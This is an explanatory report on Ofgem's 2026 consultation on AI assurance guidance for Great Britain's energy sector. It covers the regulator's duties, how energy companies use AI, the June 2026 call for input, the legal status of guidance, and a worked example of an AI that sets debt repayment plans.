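# Ofgem's consultation on AI assurance guidance for the energy sector

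## Ofgem, the energy companies and what AI assurance means

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published a consultation called *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* in November 2026. Ofgem asks for feedback on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance on AI assurance, which is roughly the evidence that an AI system does what it should.

### The regulator and its main duty

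Ofgem, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, dates from 2000, when Parliament merged the functions of the separate gas and electricity regulators. Licensing is central to its work. According to the *Ofgem Review* (2026), the final report of a review by the government's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), Ofgem issues the licences that energy suppliers, network operators and generators need. Companies that hold these licences are called licensees. Ofgem sets the licence conditions, monitors whether licensees comply and takes enforcement action when they do not.

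Some firms told the same review that Ofgem had gaps in digital and financial expertise. This matters for AI because a regulator with too few people who can examine how a model works has to rely on evidence the companies produce themselves.

Ofgem's principal objective is to protect the interests of current and future energy consumers. In its existing guidance on AI, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), Ofgem explains that these interests include secure supplies of gas and electricity, sustainable economic growth and support for the government's 2050 net zero target. Because it must protect future consumers too, Ofgem can allow spending that raises bills now if it keeps the system reliable in fifteen years' time. Similarly, an AI tool that made a network cheaper to run would be bad for consumers overall if it made power cuts more likely.

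Ofgem's consumer objective may change. The government plans to replace it with three equal duties on consumer protection, net zero and economic growth, according to Argus Media's *UK gives energy regulator growth and net zero mandates* (2026). This change needs legislation. The *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), which includes measures on energy regulation, entered Parliament in November 2026 but has not yet become law, so the consumer objective stands for now.

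### The companies

Most households deal only with a supplier, which buys energy on the wholesale market, sells it to them and sends the bill. Network companies deliver the energy through wires and pipes. They are monopolies, since nobody builds a second set of cables down the same street, so Ofgem's economic regulation takes the place of competition. Generators run the power stations, wind farms and solar farms. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps electricity supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. Ofgem also assesses NESO's performance, as it did for 2025 to 2026 in *End-scheme assessment of NESO's Business Plan 3 performance*.

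Technology vendors sell software to all of these companies, and more and more of it contains AI. A vendor does not need an energy licence to sell a chatbot or a forecasting tool, but Ofgem addresses its ethical AI guidance to technology companies and AI developers as well as licensees. It also treats organisations as accountable for the consequences of the AI they use, so an energy supplier is accountable if a chatbot it bought misquotes a tariff.

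Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* (2025) lists the organisations that responded to an earlier round. They include two network companies, Cadent Gas and Electricity North West, and three companies that sell energy to households, Centrica, EDF Energy and E.ON UK. Citizens Advice, which speaks for consumers, and the technology firm Cambridge Consultants also replied.

### What they use AI for

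In June 2026, five months before the consultation, Ofgem issued a call for input, an exploratory request for evidence, titled *AI assurance* (2026). It lists areas where energy companies are deploying AI. The engineering uses are forecasting demand, balancing the system, planning networks and maintaining equipment. The commercial uses are trading, pricing, running markets, billing, customer service and helping vulnerable people. Ofgem defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, a definition it takes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. This is broad enough to cover both a model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand and a large language model that drafts replies to complaints, though testing one has very little in common with testing the other.

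Forecasting is the most established of these uses. Ofgem cites models that combine detailed weather data with satellite imagery to predict how much power wind and solar farms will produce. Other models predict electricity use over different areas and periods, or the damage a storm will do to a network. System balancing uses such forecasts. If a model predicts a drop in wind at five in the afternoon, the operator can arrange other generation or ask large users to cut back. AI can also control equipment directly, for instance by deciding when a battery charges and discharges.

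Network companies need to look further ahead, to know which cables will be overloaded in ten years or which transformer is likely to fail next winter. A model that predicts time to failure lets engineers replace equipment before it breaks, and drones can inspect sites that are dangerous for people. The trade association techUK, in *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026), cites a NESO estimate that predictive maintenance alone could save the UK economy around £5.5 billion by 2030. That figure is a projection, and techUK represents technology companies. Still, Ofgem itself reports that since May 2025 AI in the sector has moved from early pilots to increasing operational use.

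Traders use AI to process live data on prices, demand and supply and to simulate how the market might move. A bigger danger here than model failure is that companies could breach competition law by using AI to fix prices or to pass sensitive pricing information to competitors.

The remaining uses affect customers directly. AI tools can summarise a customer's history for call handlers, analyse detailed consumption data to offer energy-saving advice, or switch a household to another tariff automatically. Detailed consumption data can show when people are at home. Ofgem warns that suppliers could use it to infer a household's social and economic circumstances, and that these inferences might then affect prices or access to services without the customer knowing. AI can also help to find people who need extra support, but people who are digitally excluded leave few digital records, so a model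 that learns from those records may overlook them.

These uses differ in how soon a mistake comes to light. Anyone can compare a demand forecast for Tuesday with the actual demand that day. If a model fails to flag a disabled customer who needs warning of a power cut, the supplier's own data may never show the mistake, so someone has to look for it.

### What AI assurance means

Ofgem acknowledges that AI assurance has no single agreed definition. Its June call for input used a working description that draws on the government's technology department and the British Computer Society: "measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria". The criteria can be regulatory requirements, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values.

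Measuring, evaluating and communicating are separate tasks. Suppose a supplier has a model that estimates bills for homes without a recent meter reading. The supplier measures the model's accuracy by comparing 10,000 estimates with later readings, and finds an average error of 4%. It evaluates that result by deciding whether 4% is good enough, which requires a criterion, ideally one chosen before it saw the result. It communicates by reporting the finding and its limits to someone who has to act on it, such as the board, the regulator or a customer.

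The outcome of assurance depends heavily on which criteria the company picks. The bill estimates might pass on average error but fail on fairness if the large overestimates fall mostly on people with prepayment meters. A claim that the system has been assured is therefore incomplete without the criteria it was assured against.

Ofgem stresses results over paperwork. It uses "assurance" to cover whether an AI system operates safely and securely, supports a reliable energy system, treats consumers fairly, stays robust as conditions change and has proper governance throughout its life. Assurance runs from design to decommissioning and can include technical tests, monitoring, documentation and independent review.

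Ofgem's list of assurance activities also includes internal controls and human oversight, which blurs the useful distinction between controls and assurance. A member of staff who approves each AI recommendation is a control, meaning something that lowers the risk. Assurance checks whether that person catches bad recommendations or clicks "approve" every time.

### Governance, risk management and assurance

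A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. A supplier uses an AI tool to read customers' emails and web chats and flag people who may belong on its Priority Services Register, the list of customers who can get extra help.

Governance means deciding who is responsible. The supplier makes its head of customer service the owner of the tool, gives that person the authority to switch it off and requires quarterly reports to the board.

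Risk management deals with what could go wrong and what to do about it. The team notices that the tool reads only written messages, so it will miss customers who always telephone. As a control, the company tells its call handlers to ask every caller whether they need extra support.

Assurance shows whether the control works. Suppose a reviewer listens to 400 recorded calls, picked at random, and finds that the handlers asked the question in 240. The control failed in four calls out of ten, even though the tool has an owner, the risk is on file and the instruction to staff exists. The governance chart and the risk register would not have shown this failure.

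In June, Ofgem called governance and risk management essential, but added that they may not give enough confidence about how AI systems perform in practice. The idea of assurance is much older than AI. In its response to the regulator, *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body with over 10,000 members, connects AI assurance to internal audit, which it describes as independent, objective and risk-based assurance for boards, audit committees and senior management.

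Auditors and engineers have long checked conventional software too. According to Ofgem, AI differs because companies can neither test the systems fully nor explain them completely. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and established testing methods suit it. An AI model's behaviour comes from training data, and it may receive inputs that nobody tested. The difference is probably one of degree, since no one tests every possible input to a large conventional program either. But engineers can usually find and correct the rule that caused an error in a conventional program, while a neural network may have no such rule, so assurance has to rely more on evidence about how the model behaves.

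### What makes energy different

In its June document Ofgem named four features of the energy system that assurance has to reflect.

Some of the equipment is safety-critical. Electricity and gas networks are critical national infrastructure, meaning their failure would seriously harm the country, and a fault in them can also injure people directly. A company can often release an AI product to a few users and correct its mistakes as they appear, but it would be irresponsible to do this with a model that controls gas pressure. The company needs more evidence of how such a model behaves before it goes live, and other equipment has to keep the network safe if the model makes a mistake.

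Many decisions are also made in or near real time. Electricity supply has to match demand continuously, which limits how far a person can check each output before it takes effect. In *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), which reports on sessions where companies explore regulatory questions about AI, Ofgem favours decisions that people lead and AI assists. That suits most customer service, as well as network planning, where an engineer has weeks to question a recommendation. But when a controller acts within a second, people have to lead earlier, with engineers deciding what the controller may do and when a simpler system takes over. Assurance then depends on whether those limits work rather than on whether an operator reviews the output.

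Energy models depend heavily on data from physical equipment, including sensors and internet-connected devices. A sensor can stick, drift out of calibration or drop off the network. The model may then work just as it did in testing but give a dangerous answer because the reading was false. Ofgem also mentions a subtler problem: an engineer who changes how a system samples its signals, or their timing, alters the conditions the AI component works in without changing the AI itself. Testing on clean historical data would not catch either problem.

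Failures can also spread. Ofgem gives the example of automation that shuts equipment down when it should not, potentially causing a cascade. When one part of a network drops out, its load shifts to neighbouring parts, which may then overload and drop out too. In *Futureproofing cyber regulation*, a blog post on early policy thinking with DESNZ, Ofgem also warns that the future energy system will be so interconnected that a single security vulnerability could affect all of it. The post links this to the growing number of wind, solar and battery storage operators joining what used to be a centralised system.

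For these reasons, Ofgem argues that assurance should cover the behaviour of the whole system, how the model fits with operational controls and how it performs under real conditions, as well as the model's accuracy. In its ethical AI guidance, Ofgem also suggests that the surrounding system will probably contribute a large part of the overall reliability, because the reliability of an AI component is so hard to determine. This means that a system with a mediocre forecasting model and good safeguards may be safer than one in which an excellent model controls a switch directly.

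This does not apply equally to every AI tool. A tool that summarises phone calls has no sensors and cannot cause a blackout, though it can still mislead a customer about a debt. The last of the four features is hard for any single company to deal with. For example, fifty battery operators could buy the same forecasting model from one vendor, and each could test it on its own site and find that it works. If the model then wrongly predicts a price spike, all fifty may discharge at the same moment, and their individual test reports would not have shown this risk.

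## The November 2026 proposal and how it came about

Ofgem does not yet have guidance devoted to AI assurance. Its consultation was online by 18 November 2026. In its one-sentence public summary, Ofgem confirms only that it proposes to introduce good practice guidance. Readers need the full consultation document for the closing date, options, proposed content, questions and next steps.

Ofgem's 18-page call for input from June covers the same subject, but it is not a reliable source for the details of the November proposal. In June Ofgem was still asking whether guidance would be useful at all, and it may have kept, changed or dropped any of its early ideas since. Anyone who plans to respond will need the consultation itself for the deadline and the questions.

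### The first guidance, 2024 to 2025

Ofgem's current AI policy goes back to April 2024, when it published a high-level strategic approach to AI and a call for input. In *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input* (2024), Ofgem asked how the sector should use AI responsibly and safely, aiming to encourage more innovation. It addressed energy companies that used AI or wanted to, and their technology suppliers, and it particularly invited consumer groups and charities to reply.

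On 13 December 2024 Ofgem followed its call for input with a consultation on a draft text, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2024). A call for input is exploratory, whereas in a consultation the regulator presents a proposal and respondents can object to particular parts of it. Ofgem had committed to this consultation in its Forward Work Programme for 2024 to 2025, its annual work plan.

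The draft came with seven questions. Ofgem scheduled two online sessions for stakeholders in January 2025. It also used three sessions of its AI Reg Lab to test the draft in a table-top exercise, where participants talk through a situation without running any software. This is a sensible way to test guidance, because a supplier and a network company can reach different answers when they apply a seemingly clear phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" to the same case.

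Energy UK (2025), a trade association whose members include suppliers and generators, welcomed Ofgem's attention to AI and described its members as optimistic about the technology. This is some evidence that the industry did not see the guidance as a threat, but only weak evidence that it was enthusiastic about the guidance. Companies that want to use more AI have good reason to prefer guidance to new licence conditions.

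Ofgem published the first edition of its ethical AI guidance on 20 May 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). This was 13 months after its call for input. It had already promised the guidance in its Forward Work Programme for 2025 to 2026.

### Assurance comes up in 2026

Ofgem held workshops in January and February 2026 and published a second edition of the guidance that May, adding, among other things, a new practice on explainability. It gave several reasons for the update. AI had become much more capable, which made governance and risk management more important. The energy system was becoming more decentralised and more dependent on data, and digital infrastructure was using more and more electricity. Ofgem also cited an independent review of AI deployment in the electricity networks, which had highlighted the need for clear accountability and proportionate assurance.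 A month later, Ofgem asked the sector about assurance.

Companies had also raised the subject. Participants in the February 2026 session of the AI Reg Lab called governance and assurance critical, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026). One of the six lessons from the July session was that oversight should be proportionate to risk. Ofgem does not present the February findings as its own position, but it considers the themes from both sessions when it reviews its approach to AI. Table-top discussions are useful for identifying the problems that companies worry about, but they provide poor evidence on whether a particular assurance method works because nobody tests a live system.

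Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026), a separate consultation that ran from 26 January to 20 March, proposed a 12-month pilot of a controlled environment for testing AI. Ofgem hoped to find the most valuable uses to test and expected the technical findings to inform its wider regulatory approach. On 3 June it decided to go ahead, as it announced in its *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026). The sandbox will open only for limited periods. Ofgem may run one or more testing rounds within the 12 months, so that it can learn from one round before the next and control costs.

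The pilot was due to start in late autumn 2026, once Ofgem had published guidance for participants and put governance arrangements in place, so the sandbox will probably produce few results before early 2027. If Ofgem writes its assurance guidance around then, it will have to rely mainly on what companies and other respondents report about their own practice. It might then revise the guidance once the sandbox has produced results.

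### Why Ofgem issued the June call for input

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after the sandbox decision, Ofgem's Emerging Technologies team opened the call for input on AI assurance. Respondents had eight weeks, until 12 August.

The main reason for the call was that Ofgem wanted the sector to develop a shared understanding of what evidence a company needs. Ofgem's ethical AI guidance describes the outcomes it wants, which are that AI systems are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. But two companies can agree on those outcomes and still disagree about how to show that they have achieved them. For example, one might regard a signed risk assessment as enough, while the other insists on six months of trials.

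Ofgem also observed that stakeholders increasingly wanted to know whether their organisations could back up their claims about AI with credible evidence. The question became more pressing as companies built AI into critical national infrastructure.

Government policy was another reason. Ofgem linked its work to the government's AI Roadmap and its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, in which the government aims for a competitive market in AI assurance and better professional skills. This gives the project an economic purpose as well as a protective one. A supplier checking whether its chatbot misleads customers and a government seeking a thriving assurance industry could both favour the same guidance but would judge its success differently.

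Ofgem's call covered AI that may affect energy system reliability, operational decisions, markets and prices, or consumer protection. It also covered how AI risks can spread across connected systems.

Ofgem gave four aims for assurance guidance: to help companies build their own capabilities, to support proportionate risk management, to help companies explain their assurance to others, including consumers, and to support innovation and responsible adoption. Ofgem wrote about these aims as if it had already decided to produce the guidance, although elsewhere in the same document it asked whether such guidance would be useful. It was probably leaning towards guidance from the start.

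### Five gaps in current practice

Ofgem's early discussions with the sector had suggested five possible challenges. Ofgem did not publish figures on how common they were or name the companies it had spoken to, so they are best treated as possibilities to investigate.

One challenge is that companies differ in maturity and take inconsistent approaches to AI governance and assurance. A large network company may employ data scientists and a team of auditors, while at a small supplier the person responsible for AI may also handle IT support. Guidance that only large companies could follow would therefore be of limited use.

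Companies also lack a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient when they have to demonstrate outcomes. The Chartered IIA reported much the same problem from internal auditors' perspective, though it was responding to a document in which Ofgem had already suggested that the problem existed.

Approaches to monitoring AI in real time are limited. A monthly accuracy report may be adequate for a model that helps to plan new cables, but it would come too late to prevent damage by a controller that adjusts equipment every few seconds.

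Some companies are much better than others at data assurance, which means checking that data is accurate, complete and suitable for its purpose. Suppose engineers have for years recorded repaired transformers as "replaced". A model trained on these records will treat old transformers as new and overestimate how long they will last. Testing the model against more of the same records would not expose the mistake.

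Finally, companies find it hard to fit AI into their existing safety and operational frameworks. An engineer can usually list the ways a valve might fail and plan for each. It is much harder to write such a list for a neural network, so a safety process that begins with this list will stall at the first step.

Of these problems, guidance could help most with disagreement about evidence, because much of the uncertainty is about what the regulator would find convincing, and Ofgem can explain that. Guidance would help less with real-time monitoring if companies lack the tools, because recommending monitoring does not provide them. That may be why Ofgem also asked about opportunities for shared tools and approaches across the sector.

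### Seven principles for discussion

Ofgem listed seven principles that any future guidance could reflect. It offered them for discussion and made clear that they were not formal requirements.

Ofgem listed proportionality to risk and impact first. It also included accountability across the whole life of an AI system, with appropriate human oversight, so someone should still be accountable for a model after the project team hands it over to the staff who use it.

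Another principle combined system safety, security and resilience. On fairness and consumer protection, Ofgem specifically mentioned appropriate outcomes for different groups of consumers. If an AI tool cut the waiting time for most callers by five minutes but made it impossible for some deaf customers to get through, the average waiting time would not show that harm.

Ofgem also proposed that companies be transparent about their AI, in proportion to how they use it and taking critical national infrastructure into account. A supplier can reasonably tell its customers that a chatbot is answering them and what the chatbot can and cannot do. But a network operator that published the exact conditions under which its AI disconnects equipment might help an attacker. It could still share those details in confidence with Ofgem or an independent reviewer.

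The remaining two principles were alignment with existing regulation on energy, cyber security, safety and consumer protection, and a focus on outcomes, including whether AI systems are safe, fair and effective in practice. Alignment is a practical necessity because Ofgem's list of relevant roadmaps, guidance, codes and standards has about a dozen entries, and producing separate evidence for each would take up time a company could spend on its AI systems.

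Most people could agree with all seven principles, but that agreement doesn't help in difficult cases, where the principles conflict. For example, a small battery operator's AI system may pose little risk by itself, which would justify light assurance under the proportionality principle. But hundreds of similar operators may run the same software, which would justify more assurance under the system resilience principle. Guidance would be most useful if it explained how to decide such cases.

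### What Ofgem asked

The June document contains 26 questions in nine groups.

| Group | What Ofgem wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Current practice | How companies show that AI works as intended, what tools and skills they have, and how they put governance frameworks into practice |
| Risks and challenges | What prevents effective assurance, and which risks are hardest to assess or connect to real outcomes |
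| Critical infrastructure | How much rigour is right for uses of AI that affect safety or could have a large impact |
| Consumer protection and fairness | How assurance can support fair treatment, and what risks arise when companies use AI to set prices or to sort and prioritise customers |
| Cyber security and resilience | How assurance should fit in with existing security rules, such as the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations |
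| Proportionality | What the right amount of assurance looks like for different uses, and how smaller organisations can manage it |
| External assurance and standards | Whether existing standards are sufficient, and what role independent audits and certification should play |
| Future guidance | What content, evidence and case studies would help most |
| Communication | What consumers, boards, senior managers and affected groups need to know |

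Ofgem asked six questions about current practice, more than in any other group. It evidently did not yet know how companies were assuring their AI. On its web page for the call, *AI assurance in the energy sector*, Ofgem said the answers would help it judge whether current approaches were sufficient or the sector needed additional guidance. It also used the page to invite responses from AI assurance professionals, a group it had not named in the call document.

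The question about pricing is one of the hardest to answer with evidence. A supplier might use AI to decide which customers get a discount when their contract ends. The supplier can test whether the model correctly predicts who is about to leave. But if the model works well, the discounts will go to people who shop around, and loyal customers will pay more. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether that is unfair, because the answer depends on what the supplier should be aiming for.

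### How Ofgem planned to decide, and where November fits in

Ofgem intended to weigh up three things before deciding whether to proceed: demand for guidance, feasibility and fit with its statutory duties.

Demand meant the interest and needs of stakeholders. The responses could only give an imperfect picture of these, because answering 26 questions takes time and the organisations that do so are not a random sample. Oxera, an economics consultancy, supported a framework designed for the economics and risks of the energy market. Frontier Economics, another consultancy, devoted a chapter of its *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) to what Ofgem could expect firms to provide evidence of. Consultancies know a lot about regulation, but they can also earn money by advising on it. The small suppliers that would benefit most from clear guidance may not have replied.

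Feasibility included the resources that guidance would require, but Ofgem did not specify whose. For the regulator, writing guidance takes little work compared with keeping it up to date while the technology changes every few months. For companies, the main expense is producing the evidence, which could burden small firms more because they have fewer customers to spread the cost across.

Under its statutory duties, Ofgem planned to consider effects on the energy system's resilience, how markets function and outcomes for consumers. These considerations can conflict. Strict assurance might prevent harm to consumers but also discourage a new supplier from entering the market, leaving consumers with less choice.

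Under the June timetable, Ofgem would review the responses and publish a decision or policy statement in autumn 2026. If the case for guidance was strong, Ofgem would formally consult on its detailed design in early 2027. Ofgem also promised to communicate clearly throughout, to prevent misconceptions about the scope and regulatory status of any guidance.

A consultation in November does not match this plan exactly. It could be the early 2027 consultation brought forward by a couple of months, or an earlier step in which Ofgem asks about the general idea before it works out the details. The public summary is compatible with both. Ofgem sought views on "our draft" guidance in December 2024 and feedback on a "proposal to introduce" guidance in November 2026, but this small difference in wording does not settle the question, since a regulator can describe a detailed draft as a proposal. The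 answer depends on whether the consultation includes draft guidance for people to comment on.

The stage the proposal has reached affects how much respondents can still change. At an early stage, they can argue that Ofgem should drop the idea, or add a section to its ethical AI guidance instead of producing something new. Once there is a detailed draft, arguing about particular paragraphs is usually more productive. The stage also affects how soon companies might have guidance to use. If the work that began in June 2026 takes as long as the ethical AI guidance did, it would end in about July 2027, but Ofgem's June timetable gave no date for final guidance.

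In June 2026, Ofgem asked whether guidance on AI assurance would be useful, and by November it was proposing to introduce such guidance.

### What a useful response would contain

Ofgem's June requests are a good guide to the evidence it values, even if its November questions differ. It wanted to learn what "good" looks like in practice and welcomed case studies and practical experience. It was interested in evidence that companies identify and control risks before launch and maintain performance once a system is in use. It also wanted to know how companies keep customer outcomes fair and detect, understand and deal with failures.

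Ofgem's examples of evidence include model cards (short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works), decision logs, impact assessments, technical tests, monitoring results, independent audits, incident reports and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Ofgem described the evidence it had in mind as "decision-useful". A good test of this is whether a different result would have led the company to act differently.

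A hypothetical network company might use AI to predict how many faults a storm will cause, so that it can send out repair crews in advance. If the company told Ofgem that it had a robust AI policy and took safety extremely seriously, the statement would be useless, because every company could write the same.

A far better response would explain that the company tested the model on 40 past storms and decided beforehand to accept a prediction if it came within 25% of the actual number of faults. The predictions met that standard for 34 storms. Four of the six failures involved ice, so the company now uses its old method whenever ice is forecast. The tests took two people three weeks. Ofgem would learn what evidence one company accepts as sufficient, how much work the tests took and what the company changed as a result.

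Respondents may forget to say how much work their tests took, but this matters because feasibility was one of Ofgem's three considerations. If the same tests would take a small supplier half a year, Ofgem needs to know before it recommends them to everyone. It would also be useful to hear about checks that wasted time, such as a month spent writing documentation nobody read, though companies may be reluctant to share these.

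Other organisations can supply evidence that energy companies do not have. An advice charity may notice that a supplier's chatbot has given many people the same wrong answer, including people who never complained to the supplier. A software vendor can explain which test results it could share with customers and which would reveal trade secrets. If a vendor refused requests for evidence from several energy companies, that would be a strong argument for guidance on what buyers should ask for.

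Failures are often the most informative cases, but companies have reasons to keep them quiet. In June, Ofgem allowed respondents to mark all or part of a response as confidential and asked them to put confidential material in a separate appendix. It would publish the number of confidential responses but not the respondents' names. Ofgem could still have to disclose information, for example under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 or a court order. A company with a serious failure to report could reduce this risk by leaving out details that identify a site or a customer. Others could still learn from the response if it explained what went wrong, how long the company took to notice and which check should have caught it.

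## What force the guidance would have and which duties already bind companies

Good practice guidance does not create legal duties, so an energy company would not break the law merely by ignoring Ofgem's advice on AI assurance. But the company already has legal duties that apply to its AI, and the guidance could affect how Ofgem judges whether the company has met them.

### Statutes, licence conditions and guidance

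A statute is a law that Parliament has passed. Some statutes, such as the Equality Act 2010, apply to almost every business that serves the public. Others give a regulator its powers, as the Electricity Act 1989 and the Gas Act 1986 do for Ofgem.

Licence conditions bind only licensees. Under Part I of the Electricity Act, the standard conditions automatically become part of each new licence of the relevant type, so all electricity suppliers work under the same basic rules. Some conditions are prescriptive and specify how a company must do something, while principles-based conditions state a general requirement, such as treating customers fairly, and leave the company to work out how to meet it.

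Ofgem has to follow a formal process to change these licence conditions. Before adding the current fairness condition to electricity supply licences, it issued a notice of the proposed change, sent a copy to the Secretary of State and accepted objections until 24 July 2017 (Ofgem, 2017). To make AI assurance a licence condition, it would have to follow a similar process, and companies would have time to object.

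| | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What Ofgem can do if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Anyone the statute covers | Depends on the statute; other regulators or the courts enforce many of them |
| Licence condition | Ofgem, after formal notice | Companies with that type of licence | Order the company to comply, order redress for consumers or impose a penalty |
| Good practice guidance | Ofgem | Nobody | Nothing for that reason alone, though it may ask how the company met its actual duties |

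In June, Ofgem said that its call for input proposed no new legal or regulatory requirements and that any future guidance would complement existing rules. The public summary of the November consultation does not repeat this, but it describes the proposal as "good practice guidance", which suggests that Ofgem has not changed its position. A company should look for an explicit statement in the full consultation before relying on that inference.

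### What Ofgem can do about a breach

The Electricity Act 1989 allows Ofgem to impose a penalty if a company has broken a relevant condition or requirement, or has missed a prescribed standard of performance. Ofgem must first publish a notice that identifies the condition, requirement or standard, describes what the company did wrong and proposes an amount. It must then allow at least 21 days for objections. Good practice guidance is not a condition, requirement or standard of this kind, so Ofgem cannot fine a company simply for departing from it.

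The penalty has to be reasonable in the circumstances, and the Electricity Act caps the penalty and any compensation combined at 10% of the company's turnover. For example, a supplier with a turnover of £2 billion would pay at most £200 million for one contravention. If Ofgem ordered it to pay £150 million in compensation, the penalty could not exceed £50 million. The split matters to customers because penalties go to the Treasury.

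Ofgem can also issue provisional and final orders, and *The Enforcement Guidelines* describes tools it may use instead of its statutory powers. Individuals face harsher consequences under competition law. If a company's AI fixed prices with its rivals, Ofgem could impose a penalty of up to 10% of global turnover and ask a court to disqualify directors for up to 15 years. IT managers can also be personally responsible.

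Under Ofgem's current guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach. A company that buys its AI from a vendor is still responsible, although its contract can let it recover money from that vendor.

### The ethical AI guidance

Ofgem groups its good practices for safe, secure, fair and sustainable AI under governance, risk and competencies.

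On governance, Ofgem wants companies to have a clear strategy for AI, suitable policies and named people who are accountable from the first idea to decommissioning. Decision-makers should receive useful information, such as performance figures and audit results. Small companies can use less formal arrangements. For example, a business run by two people who already discuss its chatbot every week doesn't need an AI committee.

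Under the risk section, a company should first decide whether AI is the right technology by comparing it with conventional alternatives, then assess what could go wrong and whether the surrounding system could contain a failure. Ofgem also includes some less obvious risks. Staff may lose the skills they need to take over from the AI, a company may overreport good results, and people may trust the AI too much or too little, either of which makes human oversight less useful.

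In the competencies section, Ofgem recommends basic AI knowledge for all staff, further training for particular roles and a way of keeping up with new developments.

The second edition adds a practice on transparency and explainability, with an accompanying appendix. Transparency includes telling people when they are dealing with AI and what information it uses. Explainability means giving them an explanation they can understand and, if necessary, challenge. Ofgem also suggests keeping records of the basis for AI decisions and giving users a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong or biased. Companies do not necessarily have to reveal their code or datasets.

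Ofgem made these additions partly because of the growing use of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with several steps and little or no human oversight, but it did not add a separate practice for such systems. For example, an AI agent might read a customer's complaint, correct the meter reading, issue a refund and send an email. If it changed the reading for the wrong meter, a record of the email alone would not show the mistake. The company would need a record of each step and would have to decide which steps the agent could take without approval. The general advice on records and oversight is relevant, but companies have to work out how to apply it.

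### What the guidance leaves open about evidence

Ofgem advises companies that rigorous testing is likely to be essential before they use AI, and that developing metrics may help. But it does not say how much testing is enough. One supplier could test a billing tool on 200 accounts and another on 20,000, and both could reasonably believe they had followed the guidance.

The guidance also doesn't specify acceptable error rates or when a company needs an outside reviewer. It recommends "sufficient assurance" for systems whose workings nobody can fully explain, then leaves the company to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. Ofgem accepts that measuring the overall uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible, which makes that decision harder.

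Ofgem has a good reason for avoiding fixed rules, because it is very difficult to write rules that cover every eventuality when the technology changes so quickly. A maximum error of 5% might be too strict for a tool that sorts emails and far too lax for one that controls a gas valve. But Ofgem could publish worked examples without turning them into rules. If it described three real tools, the tests each company ran and why those tests were enough, other companies could compare their own evidence with these examples.

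### Existing duties: an AI that sets repayment plans

Suppose a supplier uses AI to set monthly repayments for customers in debt, based on the size of the debt, past payments and energy use. For a disabled customer who owes £900 and can afford to repay only £30 a month, it sets repayments of £75 a month for a year, on top of paying for her current energy use.

The supplier's licence already covers this case. *Standard conditions of electricity supply licence* (2024), from Ofgem's governing body, the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, begins with a condition on treating domestic customers fairly. It also requires suppliers to take a customer's ability to pay into account when they set instalments. The supplier will struggle to show that it did this if the model never receives information about the customer's income and essential spending. Suppliers also have a duty of operational capability,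 so arguing that nobody on the staff understood the tool would not help.

In its 2025 response to the draft ethical AI guidance, Energy UK pointed out that companies could use AI to tailor their responses to customers, and that people might then get different levels of service depending on, for example, how much they owed. It thought the draft did not reflect this.

Data protection law applies because the model uses personal data. The supplier has to tell customers why it processes their data, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. The law adds safeguards when a company makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The customer must be able to respond to the decision, contest it and have a person review it. A plan that could force her to turn off the heating probably counts as a significant decision.

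A supplier might try to avoid these safeguards by having an employee approve every plan. But an employee who approves 300 plans an hour without opening the accounts is hardly providing meaningful human involvement. To do that, the employee needs time to look at each case, enough information to spot a bad plan and the authority to change it.

The customer also needs a useful explanation. Ofgem refers companies to the data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, and suggests that they may need to give the main factors behind a decision that materially affects a consumer. A statement such as "We use automated tools to support our customers" would not explain why her payment is high. If the supplier told her it had set a high payment because her energy use was high, she could reply that she runs medical equipment at home.

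That reply could also matter under equality law. Suppose the model treats high energy use as a sign that a household could easily cut back, and so sets higher payments. That rule would apply to everyone but may put disabled people at a particular disadvantage. If it does, and the supplier cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, the rule is indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended it. The supplier must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, perhaps by letting them arrange a plan by phone if they cannot use the online form.

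Equality law does not protect people simply because they are poor. A model could set unaffordable payments for low-income customers of every age, sex and ethnicity without discriminating on any protected ground. The licence conditions are therefore important because they protect customers whom equality law may not.

Cyber rules are less central here because the NIS Regulations cover only the most critical operators, above set thresholds, and concern the systems that essential services depend on. A tool that only calculates repayments would probably not be such a system. If it could also switch thousands of smart meters to prepayment remotely, an attacker who controlled it could do far more damage, and the supplier would need to check again whether the regulations apply. In either case, data protection law requires the supplier to keep customers' data secure.

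These duties already forbid many bad outcomes, but they give less guidance on what evidence the supplier should collect. Data protection law comes closest, because it requires an impact assessment before a company processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. But even a careful assessment does not settle how many repayment plans the supplier should test or how many unaffordable ones are too many, and assurance guidance could help most with questions like these.

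### The 2026 cyber proposals and the Energy Independence Bill

The government and Ofgem want to extend cyber regulation to more energy companies. In a January 2026 blog post, Ofgem said the services and thresholds in the NIS Regulations were almost a decade old, so they predate many of the smaller operators now on the system. It also cited figures showing that half of small businesses had had a cyber attack or breach in the past year.

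Later in 2026, Ofgem and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Whole energy cyber resilience requirements* sought views on a new approach for gas and electricity operators in Great Britain. The UK government proposed that all Ofgem licensees should have baseline cyber resilience. It also proposed to review the rules so that they still cover the most critical operators. It cited a recent cyber attack on Polish energy infrastructure as evidence that companies of every size need protection.

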